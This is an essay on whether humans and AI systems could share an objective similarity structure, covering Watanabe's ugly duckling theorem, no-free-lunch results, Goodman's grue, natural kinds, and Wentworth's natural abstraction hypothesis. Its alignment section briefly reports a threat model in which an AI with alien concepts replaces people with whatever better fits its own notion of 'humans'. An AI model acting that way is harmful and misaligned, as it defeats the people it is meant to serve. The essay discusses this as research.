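# Is there an objective similarity structure that humans and AI could share?

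## The question and the ideas it needs

A similarity structure is the pattern of which things in a set count as more or less alike. People have similarity structures for animals, colours and most other things they can name, and an artificial neural network acquires one as it trains. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any such pattern belongs to the world or only to whoever compares things. The answer now matters in practice to AI safety researchers, because some hope that capable AI systems will come to group things roughly as people do, and others expect that they will not.

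Sorting a whale, a tuna and a cow by body shape puts the whale with the tuna, while sorting them by descent puts it with the cow. Both groupings are consistent and neither gets a fact wrong, which raises the question of whether either is correct. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, discussed the whale in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* and placed it at the edge of both groups. He considers "fish" more useful for studying body shape and "mammal" more useful for studying metabolism or the genome, and says these subjects cover far more of what biologists want to know. This ranks the groupings by how many purposes each serves, but it doesn't make one true and the other false.

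People switch easily between such ways of sorting. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* reports a study in which roughly 350 children grouped living things and then grouped them again. The first time, 59% of their explanations were taxonomic (these are the same kind of creature) and 19% were ecological (these live or feed together). The second time, 17% were taxonomic and 55% were ecological.

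Adults who know a subject well also differ according to what they do with it. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, asked University of Michigan undergraduates and Itzaj Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest to sort cards of local mammals by "putting the things together that go together by nature". The students sorted almost entirely by body form, chiefly size. Many of the Itzaj grouped monkeys, kinkajous and other climbers as tree-dwellers, and set the otter apart because it lives in water. Each group sorted its own local species, so the comparison does not hold the objects fixed. The same researchers also tested Chicago tree experts, who all worked with the same city's trees. They told the experts that one disease affected two very different trees and another affected two similar ones, and asked which disease would spread to more other kinds.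 Taxonomists chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 86% of the time, and park maintenance workers chose it 27% of the time. The workers often reasoned that the similar pair (two birches, say) was common and sickly and would pass the disease on. How people group things therefore matters for what they predict.

All these sortings depend on a choice of features. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "warm-blooded" or a combination like "red or square". Logic does not limit these combinations, so there are a great many predicates. By the ugly duckling theorem, if all predicates count equally, any two distinct things share as many of them as any other two. Properties given more weight are called privileged features, and most of the dispute is about where the weights come from.

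### How a network places things near and far

A neural network receives each input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors in the final output. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input. In a brain, the counterpart is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

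Such a list can serve as coordinates. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a thousand numbers fix a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where we can still measure the distance between two points. The usual distance between lists *x* and *y* is the square root of the sum of (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² over every position *i*. Inputs whose points are close together are similar in that layer's representation.

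Suppose a small network gave each animal two numbers, one for how streamlined it is and one for how warm-blooded. The whale might be at (9, 9), the tuna at (9, 1) and the cow at (1, 9), which puts the whale 8 units from each of the others. If we double the scale of the first number, the whale is still 8 units from the tuna but 16 from the cow, so it now counts as more similar to the tuna, although the animals haven't changed. A real network has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, few of which have a meaning anyone can name, and training sets their relative scale. A network trained to name species will tend to place photographs of dogs close together, while one trained to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones is less likely to.

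Training data alone cannot determine how to classify every case, since many different rules fit any finite set of examples. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth illustrated how strong this bias must be using images of a million pixels, each black or white. There are 2^1,000,000 such images, and a rule for "apple" classifies each one as an apple or not, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A learner with no preference among the rules would need to see about 2^1,000,000 labelled images, whereas a baby needs one or two.

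The arithmetic proves that babies have a strong inductive bias. It does not establish Wentworth's explanation, which is that the world contains only a small number of sensible things for a word to mean. A bias that evolution built into human brains would let babies learn "apple" just as fast, whether or not any other kind of learner shared it.

### Three senses of "objective"

To call a similarity structure objective can mean any of three things.

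- *Mind-independent similarity* is likeness fixed by the world, whoever is or is not judging it.
- *Convergent similarity* is likeness that a wide range of capable learners would arrive at.
- *Agreement from shared conditions* is likeness that two learners share because their data, senses, tasks or design are alike.

Similarity can be mind-independent without being convergent. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of general relativity. The theory may well be the correct account of gravity, and it says that a falling stone and an orbiting moon are doing the same thing. Yet a capable agent might never class them together on that basis, because it has no interest in gravity, lacks the mathematics, or can achieve its goals with Newton's theory.

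Observers can also converge on groupings that are not mind-independent. A banknote and a coin have little in common physically, and they are alike as money only because people treat them as money. Any observer that wanted to predict what people do in shops would still have to group them together. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the plan for this line of research, Wentworth accepts that when enough influential agents use a grouping, others come to need it too.

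Convergence also doesn't require shared conditions. Human eyes cannot detect infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts for people once their science was good enough. Learners can also agree thoroughly only because they share conditions. One reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* gave the metre as an example. Much of the world uses it, but other cultures used yards, cubits and stadia. If history were rerun, people would probably settle on some other unit, though the reader would expect them to arrive at the concept of distance every time.

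The essay gives a cleaner example, a thought experiment in which two players see the same grid of 36 pixels and can flip any pixel between black and white. Both must use short programs, so neither can memorise an action for every situation. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores for a white rim around a black inner square of 16 pixels. The first player will probably come to treat a top corner pixel and its diagonal neighbour as alike, since both lie in the top half. For the second player they are opposites, because one is on the rim and the other is inside. The players differ only in their goals, and two players with the same goal would have agreed on whether the pixels are alike.

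From cases like these, the essay concludes that learners converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and that so many conditions make the claim nearly as trivial as saying that identical systems agree. Wentworth replied that only the surroundings need to be mostly the same. Learners with different senses should still converge, though they may need to be more capable first. Differences in goals and limits should not matter either, provided those goals and limits push the learner towards general-purpose ability. A failure to converge across such differences is one of the main things that would prove Wentworth wrong. This reply answers the charge of triviality, and it also means the pixel game is not a counterexample, because the game rewards no general ability. The reader who offered the metre as an example also suggested putting both players on one board. Each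 would then have to predict the other's moves, and so would need the other's groupings as well as its own.

Observed agreement is compatible with more than one sense of "objective". Coley and colleagues found that Itzaj Maya and American students draw their strongest inferences at the same level of classification, that of "oak" and "trout" rather than "tree" and "fish". Medin and Waxman's *Conceptual organization* describes two anthropologists' explanations for this kind of cross-cultural agreement. Brent Berlin held that these groups stand out in nature, while Scott Atran attributed the agreement to universal properties of the human mind. If Berlin is right, a machine should find the same groups, but if Atran is right, it might not, because it could lack properties that human minds share. Studies of people alone cannot easily distinguish between these explanations, and comparing AI models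 with one another presents a similar difficulty when the models have similar data and designs.

### Why shared concepts matter for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what a person does and infers what the person wants. It shows that a machine that neglects the person's concepts can get the person's values systematically wrong. For example, if a gardener steps around a bed of seedlings, a machine that classes seedlings as lawn will conclude that the gardener dislikes walking on grass. To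 avoid this, the paper proposes inferring concepts and values together.

If humans and AI shared concepts, people could hope to read an AI system's thinking, because its internal representations would correspond to things they already understand. They could also convey what they mean to the system, since a word like "honest" would refer to the same thing for both. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI safety, suggests that alignment might then be a matter of finding the right concept inside the system and building a goal from it. It adds that a specific moral doctrine, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a concept that every mind would form.

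Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect humans and AI to share concepts. It holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same class of abstractions of the physical world, and that these are mostly the ones people already use. On this account, very little of the information about any part of the world affects things far away, and an abstraction summarizes the part that does. A full description of a wheel's atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful are enough to predict how the wheel will move a cart. In a gas, chaos soon erases almost everything about the present state except the average energy. *Natural Latents* gives this average energy as an example of a "natural latent", the mathematical form of the idea. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 claim that increasingly capable models converge toward one shared statistical model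 of reality, rests on a similar intuition.

The hypothesis thus combines a claim about mind-independent similarity (which information survives at a distance) with a claim about convergent similarity (which summaries capable learners will use). Wentworth connects the two by arguing that a system could do without natural abstractions only by using exponentially more computation or data, so in practice highly capable systems will use them. Wentworth also argues that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. A commenter on the research plan objected that the success of science supports only a "useful abstraction hypothesis", whereas alignment gets much easier only if the useful abstractions are also unique. Another pointed out that when even the best summary is too large for a mind to hold, the mind has to leave something out, and what it can do without depends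 on what it wants. The second objection seems harder to answer, because human values may well be too complicated to summarise without loss.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes what would follow if the hypothesis were false. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI system. Full alignment with human values would then be impossible, and so would reliable instruction-following, because the system could not represent what the instructions mean. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, would yield at best rough correlations that break in new situations. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that concept better. Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a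 world, and puts the probability that we live in one at perhaps 10–20%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the opposite. Point 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, describes AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and not built from the concepts people use. Replying to Wentworth two years later, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons belong to the purely predictive side of the natural world. He expected concepts to do with actions to match less well, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them, to differ most. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky considers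 human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction.

A commenter replied that human values may depend on human internals, but so does human behaviour, so an AI that has to predict people will need some representation of what they want. This is a good reason to expect the AI to have the concept somewhere but, as the commenter granted, not a reason to expect it to act on that concept. Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current methods can aim an AI at any chosen target, even when the concept is available. Wentworth doubted that this was where they disagreed, because he had no great hopes of aiming an AI through training anyway.

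Finding that networks and people group animals or household objects the same way would do little to settle the disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, because both could have predicted it. Agreement about what counts as harm, consent or acceptable risk would be much stronger evidence for Wentworth's side, unless it came only from training on human writing about them.

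## What the ugly duckling theorem proves

The ugly duckling theorem seems to imply that humans and AI have no similarity structure to share. The pattern recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe set it out in his 1969 book *Knowing and Guessing* and named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story. Using only counting, Watanabe argued that if similarity means having many properties in common, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

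### The proof

Suppose birds differ in only two yes-or-no features, whether they are white and whether they are large. There are then four types of bird: the swan (white and large), the white duck (white and small), the black swan (dark and large) and the moorhen (dark and small). Each predicate is true of some of these types and false of the rest. For example, "white" is true of the swan and the white duck, and "white or large" is true of every type except the moorhen. Phrases true of exactly the same types, such as "large" and "not small", count as one predicate. A predicate can be either true or false of each of the four types, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates.

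If we compare only colour and size, the swan has one thing in common with the white duck and nothing in common with the moorhen. This difference disappears when we count every predicate the swan shares with each of the other birds.

| Pair | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Swan and white duck | white; white or large; white or small; white or dark |
| Swan and black swan | large; white or large; dark or large; white or dark |
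| Swan and moorhen | white and large, or neither; white or small; dark or large; white or dark |

For any two of the birds, four of the 16 predicates are true of both, four are true of only the first, four are true of only the second, and four are true of neither. The swan and the moorhen differ in both colour and size, but they still share four predicates, including the compound "white and large, or neither white nor large".

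Logic gives no reason to count this compound for less than "white" because it seems contrived. Suppose the compound is called "matched", and a language has "white" and "matched" as its basic words. Its speakers would have to define "large" as "white and matched, or neither", so "large" would look contrived to them. In their basic words, the swan shares one property with the moorhen and none with the black swan. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the theorem as one case of this dependence on language, and proved a more general theorem that also covers "grue", a colour word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to challenge theories of induction.

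The general proof follows the same steps. With *n* types of object, a predicate amounts to a yes or a no for each type, so there are 2^*n* predicates. Pick any two types. A predicate true of both must have a yes in those two places and can have anything in the other *n* − 2, so there are 2^(*n*−2) such predicates. The same reasoning gives 2^(*n*−2) predicates true of only one of the pair, 2^(*n*−2) true of only the other, and 2^(*n*−2) true of neither. Nothing in the calculation depends on which two types we picked. If we measure resemblance by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number that at least one of the two satisfies, every pair gets

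2^(*n*−2) / (2^(*n*−2) + 2^(*n*−2) + 2^(*n*−2)) = 1/3.

Other measures give a different constant. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, also counts it as agreement when a predicate is false of both objects, and on that measure any two types agree on exactly half of all predicates. Any two types differ on at least one feature. If that feature is size, each predicate P can be paired with the predicate "P or large, but not both". If the types agree on P, they disagree on its partner, and vice versa, so they agree on exactly one predicate in each pair.

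The number of predicates grows very fast with the number of features. With *k* yes-or-no features there are 2^*k* types and 2^(2^*k*) predicates, which means 256 predicates for three features and 2^1024 for ten. Engineers often add combinations of features to a classifier in the hope of missing nothing, but an engineer who added every combination would make all the objects equally different from one another.

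The theorem applies only to things that differ in some respect. Two birds of the same colour and size satisfy the same eight predicates, so their resemblance is 1. If we add a feature on which they differ, however trivial, their resemblance drops to 1/3. No pair has a value in between.

### Goodman's version and the conclusion drawn from it

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman made the same count using classes of objects instead of predicates. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of *n* things, any two belong together to 2^(*n*−2) of the 2^*n* − 1 nonempty classes.

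The count was part of a wider attack on similarity. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, then everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, then no two things are similar. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same score. Goodman then considered weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. Two glasses of clear liquid look more alike than either does to a glass of red liquid, but grouping them by colour would mislead someone choosing a drink if one of the clear liquids is hydrochloric acid and the red one is dyed water. Even musical pitch has more than one reasonable ordering, since middle C is close in frequency to the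 D next to it but also belongs with the C an octave higher.

Goodman concluded that similarity, like motion, makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. He considered similarity more problematic than motion because specifying the frame makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that two bags are similar in that both weigh 20 kilograms tells us only that both weigh 20 kilograms. Watanabe reached the related conclusion that any two different objects are as similar as any other two until someone gives some predicates more weight than others.

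The airport example shows that the right weights depend on the purpose, but once the purpose is fixed, there is little freedom in choosing them. A pilot who sorted the bags by colour would load the plane badly. So weights can vary between purposes without being arbitrary, and two people with the same job may have good reason to use the same ones.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985), in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, raised a similar problem that arises when the number of properties is unlimited. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and also less than 10,001. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and both take up space. Their similarities and differences are both endless, so anyone can make the two as similar or as different as they like by choosing which properties count as relevant.

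### Where the argument can be stopped

Hardly anyone believes that a raven resembles a writing desk exactly as much as it resembles a magpie. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separated what Watanabe proved from the assumptions that turn it into this conclusion. The argument has three premises:

1. Any two things that differ satisfy the same number of possible predicates together as any other two, and this is also the number that each satisfies without the other.
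2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property, so counting predicates is counting properties.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has that the other lacks.

Only the claim about predicates is a theorem. Many philosophers nevertheless look for the fault there, and blame infinity. Real objects satisfy infinitely many predicates, and extending the proof to them takes extra assumptions. The main one is that any collection of predicates, even an infinite one, can be joined by "or" or by "and" into a further predicate. One might object that nobody could finish saying such a thing. Blumson replies that infinite combinations often have short names: "is an odd number of years old" covers "is one year old", "is three years old" and so on without end. The stronger reply is that the finite cases are bad enough. A die can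 land in six ways, which gives 64 predicates about how it lands, and any two different results share 16 of them. No infinity enters into that count, so better reasoning about infinity cannot be the cure. (In the infinite case the ratio of 1/3 is simply undefined.)

A second response is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a property. "White and large, or neither" could then be a mere phrase, while "white" stands for something real. But it is hard to find a list of real properties that is neither too long nor too short. If we keep every predicate that at least one thing satisfies, any two different things still have a resemblance of 1/3. If we keep only the most specific predicates, such as "white and large", no two different things share any, so their resemblance is always 0.

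David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, proposed an influential list in between. He accepted "and" combinations as real properties as long as something has them, but rejected all "or" combinations and all negations. Blumson, building on a 1986 argument by John Bacon, shows that these rules leave each thing with only one property. Suppose a ball has two real properties, red and round. Then "red and round" is a real property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and round", and Armstrong agreed that equivalent predicates express the same property. That makes "red" an "or" combination of two real properties, which Armstrong does not allow, unless "red" and "red and round" are the same property. The same reasoning shows that "round" and "red and round" are the same property. So "red" and "round" are the same property, and the ball has only one. Since this holds for everything,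 no two different things share a property, and their resemblance is 0.

A defender of Armstrong could avoid this problem by treating some logically equivalent predicates as different properties. But two triangles would then resemble each other once for having three angles and again for having three sides. Blumson does not claim that every possible short list fails, and a list of only "white", "dark", "large" and "small" would work well enough for the four birds. Someone would still have to justify including "white" and leaving out "matched".

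### How weights restore degrees of resemblance

Blumson keeps all the properties and rejects the assumption that only their number matters. Resemblance then depends on the total weight of the properties two things share and the total weight of those they do not. Counting only a short list of real properties becomes a special case, in which each property on the list has weight 1 and every other property has weight 0.

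Suppose we give "white" and "dark" a weight of 3, "large" and "small" a weight of 1, and every other predicate a weight of 0. The swan and the white duck share "white" and differ on "large" and "small", so their resemblance is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 3/5. The swan and the black swan share only "large", so their resemblance is 1/(1 + 3 + 3) = 1/7. The swan and the moorhen share no predicate with any weight, so their resemblance is 0. If size had the larger weight instead, the white duck and the black swan would swap places. Stretching one axis of the animal map had the same effect on the whale.

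Not every assignment of weights makes sense, and Blumson proposes a rule for them. The weight of a predicate is 1 minus its "peculiarity". Peculiarity is never negative, and a predicate that is true of everything has a peculiarity of 1 and so no weight. For any two predicates *a* and *b* that cannot both be true of the same thing,

peculiarity(*a* or *b*) ≥ peculiarity(*a*) + peculiarity(*b*).

An "or" combination therefore never weighs more than either of its parts, and an "and" combination never weighs less. The rule needs "greater than" as well as "equal to" because strict addition, as in probability theory, would give absurd results. Suppose "red", "orange", "yellow" and "purple" each had a peculiarity of 0.1. Strict addition would give both "red or orange" and "yellow or purple" a peculiarity of 0.2, although red and orange things look alike and yellow and purple things do not. The rule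 allows 0.2 for "red or orange" and, say, 0.6 for "yellow or purple".

Weighting properties still causes problems when there are infinitely many of them. A two-kilogram object is more like a three-kilogram object than a ten-kilogram one, so the lighter two must share some property that has positive weight and that the heaviest lacks. Suppose this property is having a mass between one and four kilograms. By the rule, any narrower property has at least as much weight, such as having a mass between one and 3.5 kilograms, or between one and 3.51 kilograms. The two lighter objects share infinitely many of these properties, so the total weight is infinite and their degree of resemblance is undefined. One could give weight only to properties that finitely many others entail, but Blumson considers this too ad hoc, because having a mass between one and four kilograms plainly is a way for things to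 be alike. Theories that treat similarity as a distance have their own difficulties with infinite cases.

A more serious limit for the question of shared concepts is that the rule leaves most of the weights open. "White" and "matched" are each true of two of the four types, and the rule allows either to have the greater weight. It also doesn't specify whether the weights measure importance to somebody, as Goodman thought, or the objective naturalness that the philosopher David Lewis believed in.

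### The same count in machine learning

Machine learning has its own versions of the theorem, called the no-free-lunch results. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes Watanabe's theorem as a precursor and explains the later results with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight types. Each type is either tasty or not, so there are 256 ways to divide the types into tasty and not tasty. If a learner has tried six types and has to predict the other two, four possibilities remain. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about both types in one possibility, right about one type in two, and wrong about both in one. Averaged over the four possibilities, its error rate is one half, the same as for guessing.

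Cullen Schaffer gave a general version in 1994, called the "conservation law for generalization performance". Any learning algorithm is wrong half the time on cases it has not seen, when averaged over every possible labelling of the objects. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of the pattern so far does as well, on average, as one that continues it.

This result is closely linked to Watanabe's theorem, because "tasty" is a predicate, and the 256 ways the tastes could turn out are the 256 predicates that three features allow. Any bowl the learner has tried and any bowl it hasn't get the same label under exactly half of these predicates, so the taste of one doesn't help predict the taste of the other. But Watanabe fixed two types of object and counted over all predicates, while Schaffer fixed a learner and averaged over all the ways the world might label the objects. David Wolpert's results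 from the same period also allow for chance in the labels, averaging over all possible probabilities that each kind of object has a given label.

Both Schaffer's average and Wolpert's give every possibility equal weight, and critics have concentrated on this. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that equal weight amounts to assuming a random universe, where nobody could learn anything because the next case is always fifty-fifty no matter how many cases one has seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows how extreme this assumption is. The chance that a long random string of labels can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is less than one in 500,000. Almost all the labellings in the average therefore have no pattern for a learner to find. How much the results matter in practice depends on which problems arise and how well a learner's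 bias suits them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this in a formula where a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the real distribution of problems.

Wolpert replied that people who rely on the world being regular have to justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights, and has not done so. Without assuming equal weights, one can still prove that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias. Their criticism also applies to Watanabe's theorem. Counting all predicates equally is itself a choice of weights, even though it may look neutral, and a learner that made this choice could not learn anything.

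Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that learners cannot get their weights from experience alone, by favouring the features that helped with earlier problems. A series of past problems is itself a set of data, so the same count applies to it. However many problems a learner has solved, any next problem is still possible, and equally many continuations of the series lead to each one.

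Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that turns any of 19 numbers into one of the same 19 numbers. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures whose rule gives back that same number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal proportions, the survivors will do no better than chance on a new number on day four. Selection can strengthen a bias only if the population started with one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this bias may have come from nature, since molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which would have made rules that are easy to compute more common from the start. If so, the original weights of the rules came from physics and chemistry,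 and it would be odd to call them arbitrary even though they were not learned.

### From the theorem to AI

The ugly duckling theorem shows that similarity depends on giving some features more weight than others, and that logic alone does not determine those weights. This does not establish the pessimistic conclusion that the features an AI system weights most heavily, and therefore its groupings, have no reason to match ours. Something other than logic might determine the weights, such as the structure of the world or the demands of prediction.

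The theorem applies to any two learners, so if it gave a reason to expect a person and a machine to group things differently, that reason would apply equally to two people. Yet people often agree, as the Itzaj Maya and the American students did on their favoured level of classification, so the theorem doesn't prevent learners from having similar weights.

The theorem also ignores how often things occur. If a pond has 480 white swans, 480 moorhens, 20 white ducks and 20 black swans, the count of shared predicates is the same as it would be if the black swans outnumbered everything else. But the numbers matter a great deal for prediction, because a white bird on this pond is large 96% of the time and a dark one is small 96% of the time. Two learners that began with different weights could both discover this by counting, provided they assumed that the next bird would come from the same pond.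 The supposedly contrived predicate "matched" is true of 960 of the 1,000 birds, so it expresses the most useful regularity on the pond. A learner's goals may decide which features it attends to, but the mix of birds on the pond determines how those features go together.

Knowing the frequencies still leaves a choice of how to group the birds when there are only two features to go on. Both learners would know that black swans are rare, but one could group them with white swans for their size and the other with moorhens for their colour. More features might decide between these groupings. If neck length, diet and call mostly went with size, grouping black swans with white ones would allow many more correct predictions.

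The theorem refutes the idea that accurate perception and sound logic are enough for shared concepts. A machine could know every fact about the four types of bird and still have no reason to find the swan more like the black swan than like the moorhen. Anyone who expects humans and AI to agree has to explain why both would weight properties similarly. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to do this, since it gives weight to the information that affects things far away. The theorem is not evidence for or against that hypothesis.

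Another candidate is brevity. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats each predicate as a computer program that outputs the set of things the predicate is true of. Each program is weighted by *e*^(−*β* × length), where *β* is an adjustable number, so shorter programs count more. When *β* is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and two objects are similar if a short program can turn a description of one into a description of the other. As *β* approaches zero, long programs count almost as much as short ones and the differences in similarity disappear, as in Watanabe's theorem. At values in between, some pairs are more alike than others.

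This only helps if "short" means the same thing to everyone, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with "white" and "matched" as its basic terms would need a longer program for "large". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of preferences can be described as a preference for brevity in some language. They propose instead to measure how easily a learner can reach a piece of information from everything it already has. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to pick out the whole play, while someone who has never come across it needs the full text. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate the ideal learner that this measure defines.

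If they are right, a person and an AI system will have similar weights to the extent that they start from similar information. A language model trained on human writing can reach "mammal" or "debt" as easily as people can, because the words and their uses are already in its training data. A system trained only on raw sensor readings would have to build such concepts from scratch, and might find others easier to build. Agreement between people and today's language models could then result largely from their shared starting information, and we could not use it to predict what the sensor-trained system would do.

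## Do natural kinds supply the privileged features?

If neither logic nor brevity determines which features count, perhaps the structure of the world does. A natural kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is a grouping that follows how nature itself is organised and does not depend on what people do or care about. Gold, electrons and tigers are common examples. Philosophers who believe in such kinds think people discover them rather than invent them. If they are right, a person and a machine could weight features alike because both had learned the weights from the same world.

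### Green and grue

Prediction needs privileged features as much as similarity does, and Goodman showed this with emeralds. Suppose a miner has dug up 1,000 emeralds, all green, and expects the next one to be green too. Goodman's word "grue" is a rival to "green". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives a version in which an object is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then.

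The miner's emeralds are all green, and because the miner has already seen them, they are all grue as well. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same record of 1,000 successes and no failures. But for an emerald that first comes out of the ground in 2051, the first hypothesis implies that it is green and the second implies that it is blue. The second hypothesis requires every emerald that nobody has seen by 2050 to be blue, but it doesn't require any emerald to change colour.

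Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner for it, "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before 2050 and to green things not observed before then. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050". To them, "green" would be the odd word with a date in its definition, just as "large" looked contrived to speakers whose basic words were "white" and "matched".

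A camera can sort green from blue without a clock, whereas sorting grue from bleen requires knowing when somebody first saw each object. "Green" is therefore the simpler word for a device built like a camera. This doesn't remove the puzzle, though, because it also applies to how the camera will behave in future. The camera's record so far fits the hypothesis that it will keep giving its "green" signal to green things, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that from 2050 it will give that signal to blue things.

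Ordinary words raise the same difficulty. Seeing a black raven gives some support to "all ravens are black". Seeing a green leaf does not seem to, even though the leaf is an instance of "all non-black things are non-ravens", which is logically the same claim. The American philosopher W. V. Quine concluded in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that "raven" and "black" support generalisation while "non-raven" and "non-black" do not. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). He thought that successful AI would have to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that this was one to evade. Machine learning has largely evaded it. Engineers choose an architecture, training data and an objective, and the network's preference for "green" over "grue" results from that combination without anyone having to justify it.

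### Habit and inheritance

Goodman's own solution relies on habit. People have long made predictions with "green" and never with "grue", so "green" is "entrenched" and is the word to keep using. Goodman took a similar view of kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as claiming that kinds are relevant to particular purposes, and that nothing more general makes some of them natural. Hacking adds that facts about stars or atomic nuclei may make a kind relevant, so Goodman's view does not let people classify however they like.

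The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the main objection to views of this sort. Some categories plainly work better than others, and anyone who denies that the better ones correspond to real kinds must explain their success some other way. Habit also gives us little reason to expect agreement with machines that do not learn from human writing. Their entrenched words might differ from ours, and if those words had worked equally well so far, Goodman would have had no grounds for calling them worse.

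Quine looked for the explanation in evolution. Wikipedia's article *Natural kind* quotes his argument that a standard of similarity must in some sense be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard, every stimulus would be equally like every other, and the animal could never form a habit. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints the passage in which Quine credits natural selection with fitting this inherited sense to the regularities of nature. Quine added that people's standards of similarity change and multiply as they grow up, and that science eventually develops standards far removed from the animal ones. For example, colour is prominent in how things look to us but is of little use in physics for classifying them.

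The grue puzzle is a problem for this explanation. Until 2050, creatures that expect emeralds to be green and creatures that expect them to be grue will make the same choices and leave just as many descendants, so selection cannot have favoured either. In Ebtekar and colleagues' model, selection likewise strengthened a bias only if the first generation already had one. Quine's defenders can fairly reply that he was using science to explain why induction works for creatures like us, not to justify it to someone who doubted science altogether. Even so, something other than selection must explain the original bias.

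Natural selection also fitted people's sense of similarity to the needs of their ancestors. AI systems do not have those ancestors, and training fits their sense of similarity to different goals. Quine's theory therefore gives more reason to expect people and AI to agree about similarity in the sciences, where people have corrected their inherited standards against evidence, than in everyday life.

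### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis, another American philosopher, wanted a difference between green and grue that didn't depend on habit or ancestry. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Resemblance then can't be measured by counting shared properties, as in the ugly duckling theorem. Lewis wrote that "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". He therefore proposed that a small minority of properties are "natural", and that these make the things that share them resemble each other and give things their causal powers. Natural properties would supply the weights that Blumson's rule leaves unspecified.

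Naturalness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* treats being electrically charged as more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being made entirely of carbon dioxide as more natural than being a cappuccino. Lewis expected the perfectly natural properties to come from physics. Being metallic is somewhat natural because every metallic thing has at least one of a family of closely related, more basic properties. Being grue is much less natural than being green.

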